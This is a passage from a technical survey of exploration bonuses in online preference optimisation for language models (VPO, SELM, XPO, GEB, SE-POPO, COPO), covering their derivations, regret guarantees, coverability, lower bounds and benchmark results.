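Here $\ell(r)$ is the usual loss for fitting the labels, $J^*(r)$ is the best penalised score any policy could reach if $r$ were true, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the optimism. With $\alpha = 10$, raising $J^*$ by 0.3 offsets 3 units of loss, so training can favour a reward function that makes the observed labels up to $e^3$, or about 20, times less probable. Li and Yan describe this as choosing the most promising reward function within a confidence region, the set of functions that fit the data almost as well as the best one.

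Preference labels depend only on differences between rewards, so adding 1,000 to every reward for a prompt would raise $J^*$ by 1,000 and leave the fit to the labels unchanged. Without a further condition, the learner could make $J^*$ arbitrarily large.

In *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (VPO), Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024) fix the constant with a *calibration policy* $\pi_{\text{cal}}$, allowing only reward functions that average zero over its responses. Such a function can give a response a high reward only by scoring it well above the calibration policy's average response.

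The condition also makes $J^*$ easy to compute. Let $\pi_r$ be the policy that is optimal under $r$. By the equation behind DPO, $r(x,y) - \beta\log\big(\pi_r(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ has the same value for every response $y$, and that value is the best penalised score on the prompt. It therefore doesn't matter which responses we average it over. Averaged over the calibration responses, the reward part is zero, which leaves

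$$J^*(r) = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{cal}}}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

A reward function's optimal policy gets a high score exactly when it makes the calibration responses much less likely than the reference model does. VPO adds $\alpha\beta$ times the average of $\log\pi(y \mid x)$ over calibration responses to the DPO loss, so minimising the total lowers the probability of those responses. Cen and colleagues reverse the term's sign to get pessimism for training on fixed datasets, where an untested response may look good without being good.

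*Self-Exploring Language Models* (SELM; Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) derives almost the same loss as VPO in a different way. (This Zhang is not the Zhang of DEPO.) It measures each response's reward relative to the reward of a response from the reference model, so the constant cancels. The result is VPO's term with the reference model as the calibration policy. In each round, the model writes one new response per prompt, a small ranking model compares it with two responses already in the dataset, and the best and worst of the three form the pair. The trained model then becomes the reference for the next round, so the bonus pushes each model away from the previous one rather than from the original model.

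Cen and colleagues prove that VPO's regret grows only with the square root of the number of rounds, but their bound includes a factor of $e^{2C + C/\beta}$, where $C$ limits the size of the reward function's weights. For $C = 1$, this factor is about 160,000 at $\beta = 0.1$ and about $10^{44}$ at $\beta = 0.01$. The proof therefore doesn't show that VPO avoids the exponential delay that can occur with online DPO.

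### Exploratory preference optimization

Xie and colleagues designed exploratory preference optimization (XPO) to avoid that delay. The algorithm takes a number of rounds $T$, a penalty strength $\beta$ and an optimism strength $\alpha$, and works as follows:

1. Set the policy equal to the reference model and start with an empty dataset.
2. Take a prompt $x$. Draw one response from the current policy and a second, $\tilde y$, from the reference model.
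3. Ask which response is better, and add the labelled pair to the dataset.
4. Compute the next policy from all the data so far, using the loss below.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for $T$ rounds, then return whichever policy has the best penalised score, which validation data can estimate.

Step 4 contains the only change to the DPO loss:

$$\pi^{(t+1)} = \arg\min_{\pi\in\Pi}\Big\{\alpha\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log\pi\big(\tilde y^{(i)} \mid x^{(i)}\big) \;-\; \sum_{i=1}^{t}\log\sigma\big(\beta\log u(y_w^{(i)}) - \beta\log u(y_l^{(i)})\big)\Big\}$$

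$\Pi$ is the class of policies that training can choose from, and $u$ is again the ratio of a policy's probability for a response to the reference model's. The second sum is the ordinary DPO loss. The first is the exploration bonus, which takes one extra line of code. The bonus pushes down the probability of every response drawn from the reference model so far, including those that won their comparisons, even though the DPO loss pushes the winners' probabilities up.

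It isn't obvious why making familiar responses less likely counts as optimism. The explanation again starts from the equation behind DPO, which for the optimal policy $\pi^*$ gives

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = r(x,y) - V^*(x)$$

for every response $y$, where $V^*(x)$ is the best penalised score on the prompt. For a response $\tilde y$ from the reference model, we can rearrange this to

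$$V^*(x) = r(x,\tilde y) + \beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tilde y \mid x) - \beta\log\pi^*(\tilde y \mid x)$$

If we assume that a candidate policy is optimal, the formula gives the best achievable score implied by the probability that policy assigns to $\tilde y$. The reward and the reference probability are the same for every candidate, so a lower probability for $\tilde y$ implies a higher best score. XPO minimises $\log\pi(\tilde y \mid x)$ and so favours policies that imply a high best score.

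The equation holds for each individual response because adding a token to a text has only one possible outcome. Xie and colleagues don't expect their method to work unchanged when actions have random outcomes.

Their two-response example shows how the bonus works. The common response has reward ½ and the rare one has reward 1, and at $\beta = 0.02$ the reference model gives the rare one with probability 0.0019. Treating the reference model as optimal implies a best score of about 0.5. The truly optimal policy gives the common response with a probability of 7 in a billion, which implies a best score of 0.875, the correct value. As long as every pair compares the common response with itself, the DPO loss can't distinguish the two policies, so the bonus determines the choice and favors the second policy after the first round. The next pair almost certainly compares the rare response with the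 common one, whereas online DPO may need more than 259 rounds to produce such a pair.

The coefficient $\alpha$ must also be small enough for the data to correct mistaken optimism. Suppose the rare response's true reward is 0. The common response then wins 62% of their comparisons, and the optimistic policy's DPO loss is on average 0.092 higher per comparison than the reference model's. But the bonus favours the optimistic policy by about $18.7\alpha$ per pair, so the learner will drop the rare response only if $\alpha$ is below about 0.005. More data doesn't change this threshold, because the loss and the bonus are both sums that gain one term with every pair. Xie and colleagues' theorem instead sets $\alpha$ lower for longer runs, roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$.

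### Coverability

The theorem assumes that $\Pi$ contains the optimal policy and that $\beta\,|\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})|$ never exceeds some limit $V_{\max}$ for any policy in the class. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the policy XPO returns then falls short of the best penalised score by at most a constant times

$$(V_{\max} + R_{\max})\; e^{2R_{\max}}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{cov}}(\Pi)\,\log(|\Pi|\,T/\delta)\,\log^2 T}{T}}$$

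where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies in the class. Leaving logarithms aside, halving the shortfall takes four times as many rounds.

The new quantity is the *coverability* coefficient $C_{\text{cov}}(\Pi)$. For a single prompt, it is

$$C_{\text{cov}}(\Pi) = \inf_{\mu}\;\sup_{\pi\in\Pi}\;\sup_{y}\;\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}$$

To compute it, imagine someone who knows the whole class of policies and picks one sampling distribution $\mu$ to cover all of them as well as possible. The coefficient is the largest factor by which any policy's probability for any response still exceeds $\mu$'s. Coverage by the reference model uses the same ratio but fixes $\mu$ at $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. In the two-response example, where the class contains only the reference model and the optimal policy, the two coefficients compare as follows:

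| $\beta$ | Coverage coefficient of the reference model | Coverability coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 12 | 1.9 |
| 0.02 | 518 | 2.0 |
| 0.01 | 268,000 | 2.0 |

The coverability coefficient is at most 2 here, because an even mixture of the two policies gives each response at least half the probability that either policy gives it. Guarantees for methods that explore passively depend on the values in the middle column, while XPO's guarantee depends on those in the last. XPO requires neither the ideal $\mu$ nor samples from it.

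The proof splits a policy's shortfall into two parts. The first measures how far the policy's implied best score falls below the true best score, and the second measures errors in the rewards it implies for particular responses. At $\beta = 0.02$, the reference model's shortfall in the example is 0.374, all of it from the first part. The bonus is meant to remove that part. Labels reduce the second part, and a low coverability coefficient limits how often a new policy can move to responses about which the earlier data provides little information.

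It is much less clear that coverability is low for a real language model. The coefficient is small in the example because the learner has only two policies. If the class contains $K$ policies, each of which almost always gives a different response, the coefficient is about $K$. Training can make a language model produce almost any text, so its coefficient could be very large unless the policies it can reach are closely related. The limit on $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ caps the coefficient at $e^{V_{\max}/\beta}$, which is again exponential in $1/\beta$.

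XPO's guarantee also includes the factor $e^{2R_{\max}}$, which is 7.4 when rewards lie between 0 and 1 but about 485 million when they lie between 0 and 10. When one response wins nearly every comparison, the labels give little information about how much better it is. Xie and colleagues point out that every earlier guarantee of this type has a similar factor. XPO's advantage at small $\beta$ is therefore clearest when rewards are also small. Li and Yan later proved that a fixed second sampler can cause exponential delays when rewards are large.

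### Which way gradient descent goes

The theorem also assumes that step 4 finds the policy with the lowest loss in the whole class. Actual training starts from an existing policy and reduces the loss in small steps, so it may end at a different policy.

We can check this on the two responses. Let $q$ be the reference model's probability for the rare response and $p$ the policy's. Averaged over responses from the reference model, the bonus term is

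$$\alpha\big[(1-q)\log(1-p) + q\log p\big]$$

A language model controls $p$ through the log-odds $z = \log\big(p/(1-p)\big)$, and the derivative of the bonus term with respect to $z$ is $\alpha(q - p)$. This is zero when $p = q$, so while the policy still equals the reference model, the bonus on average doesn't push it towards the rare response. Once the two differ, gradient descent changes $z$ in proportion to $p - q$, so the bonus makes the rare response even more likely if it is already more likely than under the reference model, and even rarer if it is less likely. With more than two responses, each one's raw score changes in proportion to its probability under the policy minus its probability under the reference model.

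In a finite batch, the bonus's push is not exactly zero, but it doesn't reliably help. With $q = 0.0019$, a batch of 100 reference responses lacks the rare one 82% of the time, and in those batches the bonus slightly raises the rare response's odds. When the rare response appears once, the bonus lowers its odds about four times as strongly. Over many batches these pushes cancel. Only the DPO term can learn from the rare response's label when it appears.

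The bonus has a very different effect if training can compare all policies at once. Suppose that, at $\beta = 0.02$, the class also includes a policy that has almost given up the rare response:

| Policy | Probability of the rare response | Average bonus term, divided by $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|
| Rare response suppressed | $1.4 \times 10^{-11}$ | −0.048 |
| Reference model | 0.0019 | −0.014 |
| Optimal policy | nearly 1 | −18.7 |

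The objective is minimised, and the reference model is at a local maximum. The optimal policy has by far the lowest value, so a learner that minimises over the whole policy class will select it. Gradient descent follows the slope from its starting point, so it can move towards the suppressed policy instead, because the objective also decreases in that direction.

In practice, labels on ordinary pairs will usually determine which responses become more likely. If early labels favour one familiar wording over another, DPO raises the probability of the preferred wording, and the bonus can then raise it further. The bonus may also make an unseen response more likely if it resembles the preferred one, because training a network on one response also changes the probabilities of similar responses. But the bonus amplifies changes that have already begun and has no separate way to find good responses.

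Zhang and colleagues derive the same gradient for SELM in a general form and interpret it more favourably. They describe the bonus as steering the model towards responses with a high implicit reward, $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. But this quantity only measures how much training has already raised a response's probability relative to the reference model, so a good response whose probability hasn't changed has an implicit reward of zero.

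Even when the bonus pushes the rare response's probability up, progress can be slow. Once the response has reached twice its original probability, plain gradient descent on the bonus alone, with learning rate $\eta$, takes about $0.69/(\eta\alpha q)$ more steps to make it common. For $\eta\alpha = 0.01$, that is 36,000 steps at $\beta = 0.02$ and 19 million at $\beta = 0.01$. The number of steps grows in proportion to $1/q$, as does the number of samples that passive exploration needs. However, these steps require no new labels, and an optimiser that enlarges very small gradients could be much faster.

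Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the bonus makes the objective non-convex, so gradient descent may not reach the global minimum, even for very simple policies. They expect the minimisation to get harder as $\beta$ approaches zero, while for $\beta$ well above the range of rewards the objective becomes convex. But passive exploration fails, and a bonus is most needed, when $\beta$ is small.

### What better exploration cannot save

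In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster (also an author of XPO), Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) study how far any algorithm could avoid these difficulties. They count labels and samples separately, since a learner can draw many responses and ask for labels on only a few. In their setup, the learner knows which responses are possible, but not how likely the starting model is to give them or which features they have. It can learn a response's features only by sampling that response from the starting model or another policy in the class.

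Their policies have the form

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\langle\theta,\,\phi(x,y)\rangle/\beta}$$

where $\phi(x,y)$ is a list of $d$ features and $\theta$ holds the weights that training adjusts. This is close to training only the last layer of a language model. Let $C$ be the largest factor by which the optimal policy exceeds the reference model's probability for any response. Foster and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, an algorithm must either label at least an eighth of all possible responses or draw a number of samples of at least the order of

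$$\min\big\{e^{\beta^2 d/2},\; e^{1/(2\beta)},\; C\big\}$$

With $\beta = 0.01$ and a million features, the first two quantities are both about $5 \times 10^{21}$, so in practice the limit is $C$, which depends on the starting model.

In the proof, one good response appears often only under policies whose weights point in nearly the right direction. To find it, the learner can either search through directions in a million-dimensional space or sample from the starting model until the response appears. Xie and colleagues' two-response example is easier because there is only one direction to search, and a learner told to try the less common response would find the good one immediately.

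So optimism can reduce the number of labels needed, but it can't generally reduce the amount of sampling below what the starting model's coverage requires. Needing fewer labels is valuable when people or a slow proof checker supply them, but less so in self-training with a reward model or verifier that takes little compute. In ReST, for example, generating the responses took the most compute.

A second theorem applies more directly to XPO and its relatives. Foster and colleagues prove that no algorithm that explores by sampling from policies in the class can always be efficient in both labels and running time, even if its running time may grow with $e^{1/\beta}$. This includes algorithms that find those policies by minimising a loss, whichever loss they use. The result relies on the randomised exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture that certain logic problems take exponential time to solve.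 The proof builds such a problem into the features, so that a policy almost always gives a useless response unless its weights encode a good solution. Minimising XPO's loss exactly would sometimes require solving that problem.

Both theorems describe the worst case, and the features of a real language model may make the problem much easier. But the theorems show that a better optimiser can't always close the gap between XPO's theorem and its training procedure.

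Foster and colleagues' own algorithm, *SpannerSampling*, does not change the DPO loss and searches by sampling. In the first phase, it draws many pairs of responses from the reference model and collects labels only for pairs whose features differ enough from those of the pairs already labelled, so the number of labelled pairs stays limited however many responses it draws. In the second phase, it estimates rewards and repeatedly samples from the reference model, keeping responses with high estimated reward more often. It does not use estimates that the first phase left too uncertain.

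The number of labels doesn't depend on $C$, but the amount of sampling grows in proportion to $C$, in line with the lower bound. Producing one response from the finished policy can also take on the order of $C$ samples from the reference model. The algorithm is therefore practical only if the starting model already gives good responses reasonably often.

Searching one step at a time could greatly reduce the computation this takes. Suppose the optimal policy gives the right token twice the reference model's probability at each of 20 steps. The factor for the whole response is $2^{20}$, or about a million, but at each step it is only 2. Foster and colleagues prove that the computation can depend on the per-step factor instead if the algorithm can return to partial responses and continue them differently. They call the result a proof of concept, and it assumes that the optimal policy has a simple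 form at every step, which simple rewards do not guarantee. Still, it supports searching over partial responses, which Gulcehre and colleagues suggested for ReST's Grow step.

### The first experiments

Xie and colleagues tested XPO by training an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three rounds. Their baseline was an iterative DPO model trained on two random responses per prompt, and XPO's setup differed only in the bonus. The reference model was always the starting model.

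| Model | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.08 | 9.4 | 73.5 |
| Iterative DPO, round 1 | 23.27 | 19.2 | 77.8 |
| XPO, round 1 | 22.14 | 18.7 | 76.6 |
| Iterative DPO, round 3 | 27.33 | 24.9 | 72.9 |
| XPO, round 3 | 29.35 | 27.2 | 76.0 |

The AlpacaEval 2 figures are length-controlled win rates, which correct for the judge's preference for longer answers. After three rounds, XPO led by about 2 points on each chat benchmark and 3 points in school mathematics. However, win rates can differ by 3 or 4 points between random seeds, which is more than XPO's lead on the chat benchmarks. Xie and colleagues left a fuller evaluation to future work. In the version they published in 2025, they describe their focus as purely theoretical and include no experiment in the main text.

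Zhang and colleagues compared SELM with iterative DPO on two models, also for three rounds. With the 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model, SELM scored 24.25 on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 22.19 for iterative DPO. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already been through post-training, SELM scored 34.67 and iterative DPO scored 33.17. Zhang and colleagues tuned the baseline's settings carefully and reused them for SELM, which makes the comparison fairer than most. The strength of the bonus, $\alpha$, still needed tuning, because a very small value gave much the same results as iterative DPO and a large one made SELM less effective.

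VPO's results are weaker. Cen and colleagues started from the same Zephyr model and took their DPO scores from the SELM paper. VPO scored 22.53, 21.84 and 22.15 over three rounds, while iterative DPO ended at 22.19. They also tried two ways of ranking responses and reported the best model from either, which favours VPO. A separate test on summarising forum posts used the same model to supply the training labels and judge the summaries. In that test, VPO's win rate fluctuated more than online DPO's but ended higher.

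If a bonus helps by finding better responses, its benefit should appear only after the first round, because in that round the bonus method and the baseline train on responses from the same starting model. The table shows each method's lead over iterative DPO on AlpacaEval 2, in percentage points.

| Method and model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPO, Llama 3 | −1.1 | +1.0 | +2.0 |
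| SELM, Zephyr | 0.0 | −0.3 | +2.1 |
| SELM, Llama 3 Instruct | +0.2 | −0.4 | +1.5 |
| VPO, Zephyr | +2.0 | −0.3 | 0.0 |

XPO and SELM fit this pattern, with no clear lead at first and a small lead by the third round. This is mildly encouraging, but every lead is within the variation that Xie and colleagues describe. VPO led only in the first round, before better exploration could have improved its data, so its lead must have come from chance, the choice between two ranking methods, or the direct effect of the extra term on training.

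The direct effect is a real possibility for VPO. In the online language-model experiments, Cen and colleagues used the losing responses as calibration responses, although their theory requires a calibration policy fixed in advance. DPO already lowers the probability of losing responses relative to winning ones, so the added term partly strengthens that existing effect. The same doubt applies more weakly to XPO and SELM, whose bonuses also change what the model learns from a given batch. Training one model with plain DPO on the pairs collected by XPO, and another on those collected by iterative DPO, would show how much of XPO's lead comes from better data.

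## How the first exploration bonuses fall short and what replaced them

Since 2024, researchers have criticised the bonuses in VPO, SELM and XPO on four grounds. The usual derivation can make the bonus cancel out. The comparisons the learner collects may not resolve the uncertainty that the bonus targets. The guarantees become useless when rewards vary widely. Finally, the bonuses don't directly measure how well past data covers a response.

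### When the bonus cancels out

VPO and SELM start from the same idea, which is to favour reward functions under which the best penalised score, $J^*(r)$, is high. Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, argue that a bonus defined this way has no effect. Their proof is short. Substituting the best policy into the definition of $J^*$ gives, for one prompt,

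$$J^*(r) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\big]$$

They then replace the reward with $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, as DPO does. The exponential becomes $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and the bonus becomes

$$\beta \log \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \beta \log 1 = 0$$

This holds for every policy, so only the ordinary DPO loss remains.

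However, the replacement drops the term $\beta\log Z(x)$. This does not affect DPO, because the term cancels in the difference between two rewards, but $J^*$ contains no such difference, so it does not cancel there. If we keep the term, the bonus equals $\beta\log Z(x)$, whose value depends on the constant that VPO's calibration fixes.

Suppose $\beta = 1$, the reference model gives two responses equally often, and a candidate policy gives them 90% and 10% of the time. DPO's replacement assigns them rewards of 0.59 and −1.61, which average −0.51 over the reference model's responses. If the reference model is also the calibration policy, VPO adds 0.51 to both rewards so that they average zero, which raises $J^*$ from 0 to 0.51. For a candidate that equals the reference model, $J^*$ stays at 0. The bonus therefore distinguishes the two policies, so the proof doesn't apply to VPO. Cen and colleagues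 point out that their term amounts to a KL divergence that pushes the policy away from the calibration policy. SELM also avoids the problem, because it uses relative rewards.

Li and colleagues concede in an appendix that the implemented bonuses work, but they attribute this to the ways the implementations depart from the theory. They object that VPO needs a calibration policy whose average reward is zero, which they consider unobtainable in practice. But this condition restricts the reward function, and any calibration policy will do, because adding a constant to the rewards can bring their average to zero. Their better objection is that VPO's experiments used losing responses instead of a fixed calibration policy.

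The argument has more force for other penalties. The usual KL penalty is also called reverse KL. The forward KL divergence instead averages $\log(\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi)$ over the reference model's responses. With a forward KL penalty, the same derivation gives a bonus proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

This is XPO's term with the opposite sign. It is highest when the policy equals the reference model, and the 90/10 policy gets −0.51. Li and colleagues prove that a broad family of penalties produces the same pull towards the reference model.

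Calibration would remove this pull as well. If rewards average zero over the reference model's responses, the reference model scores zero, because it has no penalty. The best policy scores at least as well, so $J^*$ is at least zero under any of these penalties, and above zero whenever some other policy's average reward exceeds its penalty. The problem is therefore the missing constant, not the idea of favouring promising reward functions.

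### The General Exploratory Bonus

Li and colleagues' General Exploratory Bonus (GEB) repairs the derivation differently. It makes the reward inside $J^*$ depend on the reference model, which offsets the pull of the penalty. This gives a family of bonuses that decrease as the policy's probability for a response rises. Under the usual KL penalty, their three examples are averages of $-\pi$, $1/\pi$ and $\text{arctanh}(1-\pi)$ over responses from the reference model. XPO's $-\log\pi$ also belongs to the family.

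They call a bonus optimistic if

$$\frac{\partial^2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{bonus}}}{\partial \pi(y \mid x)\,\partial \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} < 0$$

If two responses have the same probability under the current policy, the bonus should favour the one that the reference model gives less often. But training often starts with the policy equal to the reference model, and at that point responses with equal probability under the policy also have equal probability under the reference model. We therefore can't use this condition to predict how such a run will develop.

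The table shows how strongly each bonus initially pushes on the log-odds of the rare response. We calculated the values for Xie and colleagues' two-response example at $\beta = 0.02$, where the rare response starts at a probability of 0.0019.

| Quantity averaged in the bonus | Initial push on the rare response |
|---|---|
| $-\pi$ | +0.0019 |
| $\text{arctanh}(1-\pi)$ | +0.0010 |
| $-\log\pi$ (XPO) | 0 |
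| $1/\pi$ | −0.996 |

All four bonuses satisfy the definition of optimism, but they don't all push in the right direction. The first two do so weakly from the start, while XPO's doesn't. The last pushes hard in the wrong direction, because the easiest way to increase the average of $1/\pi$ is to make a rare response even rarer. Halving that response's probability raises the average from 2 to about 3.

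In practice, whole responses have extremely small probabilities. If a model gives each token in a 200-token response a probability of ½, the response has a probability of about $6 \times 10^{-61}$. At that scale $-\pi$ is almost constant and $1/\pi$ is enormous, so an implementation has to rescale the probabilities, for example by averaging over tokens. Li and colleagues also apply the bonus only to losing responses, as VPO did.

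Their regret bound grows in proportion to the number of rounds. A learner that never improved on the reference model would do as well, so the evidence for GEB has to come from experiments. They trained two models for three rounds, with a reward model supplying the labels, and measured win rates against the starting model on held-out prompts:

| Method, usual KL penalty | Mistral-Instruct-v0.3 | Llama-3-8B-SFT |
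|---|---|---|
| DPO | 78.42 | 73.11 |
| SELM | 77.56 | 74.19 |
| XPO | 79.71 | 72.40 |
| VPO | 78.57 | 71.61 |
| GEB with $-\pi$ | 81.00 | 74.34 |
| GEB with $1/\pi$ | 80.00 | 74.76 |
| GEB with arctanh | 79.71 | 74.98 |

The best version of GEB leads the best earlier method by 1.3 points on one model and 0.8 on the other. Li and colleagues tried five values for the strength of the bonus and kept the one with the best results, which favours GEB slightly. In the example, $-\pi$ and $1/\pi$ push in opposite directions, so their similar results are surprising if the bonus helps by finding rare responses.

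They also trained with the uncorrected bonus to test whether its pull towards the reference model does harm. With a Hellinger-distance penalty, it scored 1.2 points below DPO on Mistral and 2.9 below on Llama. With a forward KL penalty, it scored 3.6 points below on Mistral but 0.6 above on Llama. These results mostly agree with the theory. The evidence that GEB explores more widely is weaker. Its last-round responses were less probable under the reference model than DPO's, but the share of distinct two-word sequences was about the same (26.9–27.4%, compared with 27.0% for DPO).

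### Comparing the wrong responses

An algorithm can collect the wrong data even when its bonus targets the right uncertainty. VPO's bonus depends on how much better a response might be than the calibration policy's responses, but VPO draws both responses in each pair from the current policy. Li and Yan show how this can go wrong in an example with one good response, which has a reward of 1, and two bad ones, which have a reward of 0. The reference model produces all three equally often, and the calibration policy always produces the good one.

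The first pair misses the good response with probability 4/9. The label then says something about the difference between the two bad responses but nothing about how either compares with the good one. Among the reward functions that fit, the bonus favours one that gives the good response 0 and at least one bad response the maximum reward $r_{\max}$, since that promises the largest improvement on the calibration policy. The next policy therefore gives the good response with probability at most

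$$\frac{1}{2 + e^{r_{\max}/\beta}}$$

With $r_{\max} = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, this is 0.000045. The next pair almost certainly compares bad responses again, so it gives the learner no information about the good one. Li and Yan prove that, with probability at least 16%, VPO falls short of the best score by at least ½ in every round from the second up to round $e^{r_{\max}/\beta}/2$, about 11,000 here. Sampling from the reference model without any bonus would include the good response in more than half of the pairs.

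The example works only if the calibration policy mostly gives the good response. VPO's language-model experiments used losing responses for calibration, so they probably didn't have this exact problem. But the bonus still measures something different from what the labels compare.

The second response can instead be drawn from the calibration policy, as the theoretical version of XPO does with the reference model. This fixes the first example but can fail in another. Suppose the reference model nearly always gives a useless response with reward 0, and gives a decent response with reward 8 and an excellent one with reward 10 once in 10,000 times each. The decent response beats the useless one 99.97% of the time, and the excellent one beats it 99.995% of the time. The useless response may lose every one of thousands of such comparisons, in which case the learner can't tell whether the decent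 or the excellent response is better. If the learner compared those two directly, the excellent one would win 88% of the time.

By Li and Yan's lower bound, the confusion in this example can last for 10,000 rounds with probability at least 1/64. During that time, the learner splits its output evenly between the two and loses about 0.93 per round at $\beta = 0.1$.

Their own algorithm changes the calibration policy as training proceeds:

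1. Draw one response from the previous policy and one from the current policy, and label the pair.
2. Fit a reward function to all the labels so far, with a bonus for promising a high score relative to the current policy.
3. Make the policy that is optimal under that function the next policy.

The next pair compares the new policy with the one it was meant to improve on, so it directly tests the predicted improvement. In the first example, once the policy settles on the bad responses, the most promising reward function gives a high reward to the untested good response. The learner then tries that response and compares it with a bad one.

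Ignoring other factors, the regret grows as $T^{(\beta+1)/(\beta+2)}$. For a million rounds, this is about 1,400 at $\beta = 0.1$ and 10,000 at $\beta = 1$, compared with 1,000 for the usual $\sqrt{T}$. In return, the bound has no factor exponential in $r_{\max}$ or $1/\beta$. It does contain a factor of $\kappa^\beta$, where $\kappa$ limits how strongly the reference model favours clearly worse responses, but this is only 2.5 for $\kappa = 10{,}000$ and $\beta = 0.1$. Li and Yan conjecture that avoiding the exponential requires the faster growth in regret.

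Their theorem covers a bandit without prompts, and its bound grows with a power of the number of responses, so it is far from a guarantee for a language model. They report no experiments. In *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of sampling response pairs on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, using iterative DPO without a bonus. The final win rate against the starting model was 91.2% when both responses came from the latest policy and 89.4% when one came from the reference model. The average rewards printed for the last round are higher for the second method, but they contradict the paper's text and its main results table, so they are probably swapped.

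This supports the concern about easy comparisons, at least over three rounds. It doesn't test Li and Yan's proposal to compare successive policies.

### When rewards vary widely

The saturation of comparisons also explains the factor $e^{2R_{\max}}$ in XPO's guarantee, where $R_{\max}$ is the range of the rewards. Labels let a learner estimate how often one response beats another, but it then has to turn that probability into a reward difference. A small error in the probability causes an error in the reward difference of about

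$$\text{reward error} \approx \frac{\text{probability error}}{\sigma'(\text{reward gap})}, \qquad \sigma'(z) = \sigma(z)\big(1-\sigma(z)\big)$$

The division multiplies the error by 9.5 for a gap of 2 and by about 22,000 for a gap of 10. Xie and colleagues had left open whether any algorithm of this kind could avoid this exponential growth.

SE-POPO, the algorithm that Chen and colleagues propose, first measures progress in win probabilities. Its *preference regret* is the sum over rounds of

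$$P(y^* \text{ beats } y') - P(y \text{ beats } y')$$

where $y^*$ comes from the best policy, $y$ from the current policy and $y'$ from a chosen sampler. Preference regret is easier to limit because it never requires turning a probability back into a reward. By itself, though, it can hide a large loss. If the best response is worth 10, the policy's response 8 and the sampler's response 0, the difference in win probability is only 0.0003. If the sampler's response is worth 8, the difference is 0.38.

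Chen and colleagues prove that the conversion is safe once the sampler is good enough. If the policy's response is at most one point better than the sampler's, its shortfall in reward is at most $20R_{\max}$ times its shortfall in win probability. SE-POPO therefore improves the sampler in stages:

1. Start with the reference model as the sampler.
2. Run a subroutine called POPO, which repeatedly compares the current policy with the fixed sampler and adds a preference-based bonus to the DPO loss.
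3. Make the resulting policy the new sampler and run POPO again.

While the sampler is poor, one stage isn't enough to identify the best response, but it is enough to find a policy that beats the sampler by a constant amount. About $R_{\max}$ stages are therefore enough. The resulting bound on the number of comparisons grows as $R_{\max}^7$ instead of exponentially. XPO's error falls with the square root of the number of comparisons, so its error factor of $e^{2R_{\max}}$ must be squared, giving a factor of $e^{4R_{\max}}$ in the number of comparisons. The table leaves out constants and all other factors.

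| Reward range $R_{\max}$ | Factor for XPO, $e^{4R_{\max}}$ | Factor for SE-POPO, $R_{\max}^7$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,981 | 128 |
| 10 | $2.4 \times 10^{17}$ | 10,000,000 |

Ten million comparisons is still a lot, and the full bound multiplies that by the number of features and by $1/\epsilon^2$ for a target error of $\epsilon$. The theorem also requires $\beta$ to shrink faster than $1/\sqrt{T}$, so a run of a million rounds would need $\beta$ well below 0.001. Its main version assumes that win probabilities are linear in known features. The result answers the open question in principle but doesn't show how much SE-POPO saves at ordinary settings.

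In practice, the full bonus would require new samples from the policy during each update, which Chen and colleagues found too slow. They kept only the part that involves the sampler's response:

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi_{\text{sam}}}\left[\sigma\!\left(-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y' \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Training maximises this, so it lowers the probability of the sampler's responses much as XPO does. The main difference is that the sigmoid weakens this effect once a response has become much less likely. The practical method is therefore closer to XPO than their different guarantees suggest.

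After three rounds, SE-POPO scored 40.12 on AlpacaEval 2, XPO scored 38.23 and DPO scored 36.10. Their win rates were 73.3%, 73.0% and 72.4% on held-out prompts like those used in training, with the training reward model as the judge. Chen and colleagues consider this second test more realistic, because the same people would normally provide the labels and judge the result. But a separate judge can reveal whether a policy has learned to exploit the reward model.

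SE-POPO's answers on AlpacaEval 2 had an average length of 2,358, compared with 2,257 for DPO. Chen and colleagues expect longer answers from any bonus that lowers the probability of sampled responses, because longer responses are usually less probable. AlpacaEval 2's length correction reduces the advantage of longer answers, but some of the novelty that a bonus rewards may still just be length.

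### Counting what has been tried

The original bonuses don't track how often the learner has tried a response. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration*, instead add

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{1}{\sqrt{N(x,y)+\lambda}}\right]$$

where $N(x,y)$ counts how often the response has appeared in the data and $\lambda$ keeps the fraction finite. With $\lambda = 1$, a new response gets a bonus of 1 and a response seen 99 times gets 0.1. They call the method count-based online preference optimization (COPO).

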